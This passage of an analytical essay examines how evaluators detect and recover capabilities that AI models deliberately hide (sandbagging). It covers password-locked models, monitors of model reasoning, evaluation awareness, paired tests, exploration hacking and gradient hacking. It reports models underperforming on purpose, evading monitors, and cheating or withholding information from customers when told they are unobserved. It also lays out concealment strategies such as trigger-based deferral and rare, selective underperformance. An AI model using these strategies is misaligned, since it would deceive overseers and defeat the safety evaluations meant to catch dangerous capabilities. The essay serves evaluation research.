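In the auditing game, training models to stop refusing harmful requests nearly eliminated refusals, but the sandbagging models' scores stayed low or got worse. Such training had helped in some earlier studies, whose training data were often closer to the test.

Le and colleagues also tried to detect sandbagging, using the same direction in the activations that they had used for recovery. A detector built on school science questions caught every case of sandbagging on hazardous-knowledge questions, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. But the detector did slightly worse than guessing, on average, when the model was underperforming for a different reason from the one the detector had been built on. It needed no training and only a single pass through the model, so it could be an extra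 check that takes little compute. If it found no sandbagging, though, that would be weak evidence that there was none, unless the evaluator had reason to think the detector was built on the kind of concealment the model would be using.

### What two recoveries out of two establish

The final game had only two sandbagging models, so full recovery in both does not show that the detection rate is close to 100%. By the calculation used earlier for positive controls, two successes out of two are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true recovery rate as low as 22%, because 0.22² is about 5%. If we also count the two sandbagging models from the practice round, on which the blue team had already tried the method, the limit rises to 47%.

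The difference matters a lot for interpreting a negative result. Suppose, in the earlier example with a 20% prior probability of the capability and a 5% false-alarm rate, that a model with the capability would hide it. If training always recovers a hidden capability, a score that stays low after training lowers the probability to zero. If training recovers it 22% of the time, the probability only falls to 17%.

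Even the 22% holds only if the two models were independent draws from the models an evaluator might meet, and they weren't, since the same red team made both from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Taylor and colleagues write that they can't give any statistical guarantees with ten models and a single blue team.

The false-alarm rate is just as uncertain. With training, the blue team wrongly flagged two of three benign models, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. The team never got round to training Yew, and Taylor and colleagues think that doing so would probably have made the team less suspicious of it.

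Le and colleagues' eleven models are a less varied sample than they appear, because they come from three families and the researchers locked them all in the same way. Fine-tuning recovered at least 90% of the gap on average in each model. Eleven successes out of eleven put the lower limit at 76%, but if models in a family always behaved alike, there would be only three independent successes and the limit would be 37%. Testing more models locked in this way would not show how well fine-tuning works on models that hide a capability for some other reason.

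### How real sandbagging might differ

The researchers who make these models acknowledge ways a real sandbagging model could differ. Some of these differences suggest that its hidden capabilities would be harder to recover.

Greenblatt and colleagues point out that they had trained their models to be especially good at the task when the password was present. This made good performance easy to elicit, so a single example may have been enough to restore it. A skill that a model picked up incidentally and never displayed could be harder to elicit. Their models also follow a simple rule based on whether a password is present, while a real model's performance might depend on its circumstances in much more complicated ways. And because the locked models had learned to imitate attempts at the task, they sometimes got an answer right, and reinforcement learning could reward those answers. A real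 model might never attempt the task, which would leave no correct answers to reward.

Most password-locked models are ordinary models that had the lock added late in training. Late training may change only the surface of what a model has learned, which could make these locks unusually easy to remove. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small networks, with 18 million parameters, to apply functions to short strings of digits. Some learned the task before getting the lock, while others had the lock from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though the total was still small. This result is somewhat reassuring, but a small network solving digit puzzles is very different from a model that could plan an attack.

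Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag because of their own goals, which might also resist the training. Their tasks also all had clear right answers. People may be unable to write good demonstrations of open-ended work such as research, and training a reasoning model on another model's transcripts could disrupt how it reasons.

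Other differences suggest that detection would be easier in reality than in the game. Cedar and Oak didn't have to work out when to underperform or how to make it look natural, because the red team had trained them to do both. A model that came to sandbag by itself might have to reason about it first, and an evaluator who read that reasoning could catch it. In the practice round, the red team trained one model on the outputs of another that had been instructed to underperform. The trained model sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes, and the blue team caught it. Cedar and Oak may also not have really understood that they were underperforming, which would leave less for a probe or a direct question to detect. Taylor and colleagues think that sandbagging by today's models probably wouldn't reliably escape detection without special training, but they say they can't offer strong assurances.

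So the recovery results probably overstate somewhat how well the methods work, and the detection results probably understate it somewhat. It's difficult to say by how much, because researchers know of only a few natural cases in which a model had a capability and failed to show it. Tice and colleagues describe one in the 2025 version of their paper. Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, underperformed in one setting although nobody had instructed it to, and injecting noise brought out its full performance. Noise injection recovered between 0% and 3% of the gap in Le and colleagues' password-locked models, so an evaluator who had judged it by those models alone would have rejected a method that worked on the natural case.

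## When a capable model would respond differently to the test

To fail a hacking test on purpose, a model has to recognise the test, have some reason to do badly, and make its failures look ordinary. Weak models mostly can't do this, so evaluators who check the test on them will see little sandbagging and may measure a good detection rate. But the training that makes a later model good at hacking will probably also make it better at recognising its situation and planning ahead, which it would need to do to fail on purpose. The test could therefore work on every earlier model but miss the dangerous capability in the first model that has it.

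### A ceiling that more trials can't lift

Let d be the chance that an evaluation detects a capable counterpart that isn't concealing anything, and let h be the chance that a capable counterpart conceals its capability successfully. The detection rate is then

s = d(1 − h)

With d = 0.95 and h = 0.3, the detection rate is 66.5%. More trials can raise d, but even at d = 1 the detection rate would be only 70%. Evaluators who forgot about h would think the rate was 95%. With the 20% prior probability and 5% false-alarm rate used earlier, they would estimate a 1.3% chance that the model has the capability after a negative result, when the correct figure is 8.1%.

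The ceiling exists only if a model that conceals the capability does so on every attempt, because repeating the test then doesn't help. If every capable model instead held back at random on 30% of its attempts, one attempt would still reveal the capability 66.5% of the time, but three attempts would reveal it 96% of the time.

The real trouble is that h may rise with the capability. The figures in this table are invented.

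| Model's skill at the dangerous task | d | h | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% | 85.5% |
| High | 99% | 50% | 49.5% |

Evaluators who had tested only the first two models would see the detection rate climbing and expect it to be nearly perfect for the third.

We can split h into the chance that the model recognises the test (r), the chance that it then underperforms (w), and the chance that nobody notices (u).

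h = r × w × u

If r = 0.5, w = 0.1 and u = 0.8, then h is only 4%. A model that recognises every test and always does its best has an h of zero. Most published figures are about r, some are about u, and there is very little evidence about w, which matters just as much.

### A monitor that worked on the previous model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains some of the best evidence on how a capable model might respond differently to a test. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Another AI model read their reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor still caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes, but only a small share of Astra's.

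If evaluators had checked the monitor only on GPT-5.6 Sol, they would have measured a detection rate close to 100%, which would have been far too high for the next model. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

Astra's ability to hide also seems to have grown along with its other abilities. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about the form of its written reasoning on 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also seems to need less written reasoning, which would leave a monitor less to read. Its time horizon on mathematics problems without any written reasoning was 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6, though AISI warns that the model may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI found that the two improvements were correlated and that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning.

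*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment with a similar result. Researchers measured models' normal scores on a general knowledge test, then told them to aim for specific lower scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions sandbagged more readily.

In all these tests, the models were following instructions. A model that is better at following instructions will also be better at failing when told to, so the results show that newer models can conceal more, but not that they are more inclined to.

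### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, has increased in several sets of tests. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% over a single training run. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues note in *Propensities Please* (2026) that it can increase even during reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities.

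How often a model's reasoning shows evaluation awareness depends heavily on the test. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI models and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue them with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. In Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, the rate for Astra was 41.1%, or 50.6% at its highest reasoning setting. The rate for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7%.

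The trend is less clear at Anthropic. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi reports that the company found more evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 or Mythos. One of its data sources showed the opposite, but Anthropic seemed confident that this source was wrong.

All these figures count only what models put in their written reasoning. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true rates could be higher. If models write down less of their reasoning, the measured rate could fall while real awareness rises.

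### Good behaviour and good scores

Most of this evidence comes from tests of how models behave, and it doesn't automatically apply to tests of what they can do. A model that recognises a behaviour test may act better than usual, so Apollo regarded Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as weak evidence about its alignment. OpenAI checked for the same effect when comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol by excluding tasks on which either model had mentioned being evaluated. Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol on the remaining tasks, compared with 53% fewer on all tasks, so awareness that the models stated doesn't explain the improvement.

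A model that recognises a capability test could score higher or lower as a result. It might try harder. The score falls only if the model also has some reason to do badly.

*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models underperformed more when researchers artificially heightened the models' evaluation awareness. Programming was largely an exception. Models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to sandbag but still produced correct code. The researchers suggest that having to write code that runs makes it harder to carry out that intention.

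That would be good news for cyber evaluations, which mostly require working code, but it may not remain true. On an internal software benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol didn't sandbag even when OpenAI told it to, while Astra did.

There is little evidence that awareness of being tested lowers capability scores without any such manipulation. According to one published account, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex occasionally underperforms on biology questions without being explicitly told to. This is worth taking seriously, but we can't infer from it how often a more dangerous model would do the same.

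Refusals are a much more common reason for a newer model to score below its ability. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and partial answer as a success, the score was 90%. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, so a developer that compared only raw scores could have missed a capability because safety training had improved.

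OpenAI could correct for refusals because they are visible. It has no similar correction for deliberately wrong answers, because marking every wrong answer correct in case it was deliberate would give every model a score of 100%.

### Asking the same question in two ways

In a paired test, evaluators check whether evaluation awareness changes a model's answers by asking each question twice, once in a form that looks like an exam and once as an ordinary user might type it. A model that fails the first version but passes the second has the knowledge.

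One researcher tried this with 200 questions on hazardous biology. The first attempt kept the multiple-choice options, but advanced models took even casually worded questions for a test, so the researcher switched to open answers. The casual versions had informal spelling and punctuation. The researcher then told models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to answer wrongly whenever a question seemed to come from an AI lab's pre-release testing.

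Without that instruction, accuracy was nearly the same on the two forms. With it, accuracy was more than 50% lower on the formal questions, while GPT-5.2 did as well on the casual questions as it had with no instruction. When the researcher added a line identifying the casual questions as an evaluation, accuracy on them fell sharply too, so recognizing the test did seem to cause the drop.

This is a good demonstration, but the researcher could compare each model with an honest version of itself. Evaluators of a new model see only one version, so they would have to use other models to judge how large a gap is normal.

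Sandbagging would also be harder to detect if it lowered the model's score by less. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, a comparison using 200 questions in each form would detect a drop from 80% to 70% about 64% of the time, and a drop from 80% to 75% only about 22% of the time.

A paired test will find nothing if the model treats both forms alike. The model might hold back on every question about viruses, whoever seems to be asking, or it might suspect that the casual version is also a test. Haroen and colleagues met the second problem in a study of misbehaviour rather than capability. They told models to pursue a hidden goal only when nobody was watching, then compared prompts with and without a notice that monitoring was off. The models often distrusted the notice, sometimes because it seemed too convenient.

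To solve this, they fine-tuned the models on invented documents that made the notice credible. In one test, Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant whose customer asked about the drawbacks of a subscription. When told that monitoring was off, the model withheld the drawbacks in 11% of runs before the fine-tuning and 90% afterwards. In a coding test, DeepSeek V3.1's cheating rate rose from 16% to 58%, and it never cheated when it expressed doubt about the notice in its reasoning. A paired comparison before the fine-tuning would have missed most of the withholding and cheating.

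Haroen and colleagues treat the gap as a lower bound and say that finding no gap doesn't show there is nothing to find. Their fine-tuning also often damaged the models' reasoning, and they needed an extra training step to limit this. In a capability evaluation, such damage could lower the score for reasons unrelated to concealment.

Some dangerous tasks are also hard to present as ordinary work. OpenAI's simulation was fairly convincing. A model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But OpenAI built the simulation from thousands of real coding sessions, and nobody has a similar collection of real weapons projects to copy.

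### Whether training removes concealment

If evaluators can't disguise the test, they can try to train the model to stop hiding its capability. This worked on both sandbagging models in the auditing game, but those models had no reason to resist the training. Redwood Research says in *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* that it is "highly uncertain" about how hard sandbagging is to prevent. It expects training to stop sandbagging easily in some domains and sees little hope in others, though it thinks careful countermeasures substantially reduce the risk.

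Hubinger asks what has to be true for each kind of evaluation to be trustworthy.

| What evaluators do | What they need | What has to be true of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model without training it | The tasks | It isn't gaming the evaluation |
| Train it on the task with reinforcement learning | A way to recognise success | It isn't avoiding the attempts that training would reward |
| Train it on examples of the same kind as the test | Good examples | It isn't interfering with the effect of training on itself |

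He thinks the first kind will be unreliable for advanced models, because some evidence is easier to check than to fake. RSA-2048, for example, is a very large number whose two prime factors nobody has publicly found. A model could behave as if it is being tested until its input contains those factors. It could check them by multiplying, but evaluators couldn't supply them. Tests would never detect the capability of a model that cautious, but the model would hardly ever use it in real life either. A model that waits for evidence that is common in real use but hard to reproduce in a laboratory is more worrying.

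The condition for reinforcement learning rules out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids making successful attempts so that training has nothing to reward. Researchers reported in April 2026 that models built to resist reinforcement learning could withstand attempts to bring out their capabilities in biosecurity and AI research.

Training on good examples avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to produce the first success itself. Such training could fail only through gradient hacking, in which a model thinks in ways that change how training affects it. Hubinger expects gradient hacking to be so difficult that evaluators can probably trust this training until models are well beyond human ability, unless a model has something like access to its own weights.

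Carlsmith's more ambitious hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, existing training methods can get a model that isn't wildly superhuman to do a task it is capable of, if people can check whether the model has done it. In his example, a blue banana appears on a computer screen only if someone has hacked the computer, so the owner can easily check for success without knowing how to hack it. If the hypothesis is right, training could probably get a model that is able to hack the computer to do so, even if it hates the idea.

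The argument for this is that the model already has the knowledge and the banana provides a clear training signal. The argument against it is exploration hacking, which is hard to overcome if nobody can show the model what a successful attempt looks like. Carlsmith is unsure which argument is stronger, and he also states a weaker hypothesis that covers only tasks people can already do.

He adds that a model might decide not to risk failing on purpose. If it fails at something that people or other AI systems know how to do, they can write a demonstration and train the model on it, which could change the motives the model was protecting. The model may not know which tasks are safe to fail, and that uncertainty, rather than the power of training, would keep it honest. Evaluators would therefore have to predict what the model believes about them. If they can't say in advance which tasks are the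 rare exceptions, a failure on any particular task will still leave some doubt.

In an essay for Redwood Research on when elicitation bounds risk, Josh Clymer breaks the case for training into claims that a developer would have to defend: that the model's underperformance occurs during training, that training penalises it, and that the penalty removes it.

Clymer has another reason to doubt the first claim, besides the possibility that the training set leaves out the crucial task. A model may be able to tell its own text from somebody else's. It could then imitate human demonstrations as well as possible during training, but still hold back when it writes its own answer in the test. Developers could make this harder by mixing human and model text irregularly within each demonstration.

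Training penalises underperformance only if people can recognise or demonstrate better work. That becomes difficult if a model is superhuman at the task, or just good at it in an unusual way. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts. Training a model to work like a person could therefore make it perform worse, and evaluators might mistake that weaker performance for the limit of its ability.

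Even when training does penalise underperformance, it may not remove all of it. If a model holds back on one training task in 200, possibly the dangerous one, the average error barely changes, so training puts little pressure on the model to stop. Clymer also worries about skills that a future model might pick up over a month of work. If developers can't train a model over such long periods, they may have no way to bring those skills out.

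These claims can be added to the simple model. Let q be the chance that training removes the concealment, so that

s = d(1 − h(1 − q))

If each of Clymer's three claims has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, q is about 73%. With d = 0.95 and h = 0.3 as before, the detection rate rises from 66.5% to 87%. If each has a 50% chance, q is 12.5% and the detection rate is 70%, so the training improves detection very little.

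Hubinger and Clymer disagree less than they seem to. Hubinger is most confident about training on examples of the test task itself, while many of Clymer's doubts are about cases where good examples are missing or unlike the test. Good examples and quick checks are available for attacks on known software flaws, so q should be high there. Both are scarce for novel weapons, the subject of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, so q should be much lower for them.

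### Reasons to expect little sandbagging so far

All of this matters only if models have some tendency to sandbag, and the evidence that they do so without being told to is weak. Haroen and colleagues first looked for models that would fake good behaviour without instructions, but none of the 13 open-weight models they tried did so reliably. The models either declined to misbehave out of honesty or misbehaved while acknowledging that they were being evaluated. This tested behaviour rather than capability, but it suggests that the motive for strategic underperformance may be rare too. OpenAI also stresses that its findings on Astra come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

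According to thezvi, Anthropic also defends its check of 1,000 transcripts from Opus 4.6 by arguing that a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its reasoning, even if it doesn't mention it every time. This argument has some force, because a model that sandbagged in all 1,000 transcripts and mentioned it just 1% of the time would almost certainly mention it at least once. If it sandbagged in only 50 of them, the chance of at least one mention at the same rate would be 39%. The check is therefore much better at ruling out widespread sandbagging than selective sandbagging, and it will get worse if models gain more control over what they write.

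Clymer thinks a sandbagging model would face a dilemma. If it underperforms on a few tasks, those scores will look odd beside the rest. If it underperforms on many, engineers trying to improve it may train the habit away without knowing it was there. It may also find it hard to judge how badly to perform, so its scores might fall below the trend set by earlier models. Clymer also argued that models could barely reason about deception, but Astra's performance has made that argument harder to rely on.

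Looking for odd scores works only if models that aren't underperforming on purpose score consistently across tests, and Astra's scores are quite uneven. It reached OpenAI's highest level for cyber capability, but scored 0% on a test of predicting which proteins bind to a target, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also slightly worse than Sol at designing DNA sequences. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which excluded refusals, measured a fall from 67.6% to 61.6% on one biology test but the highest scores it had seen on two others.

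This pattern has possible explanations other than sandbagging. A version of Astra with less refusal training also scored 0% on the protein test, and OpenAI has since decided to retire that test, partly because the name of a setting revealed how many answers were correct. More training on software than on biology could explain much of the rest. If ordinary training can change scores this much, a model that deliberately scored six points lower on a biology test would not stand out.
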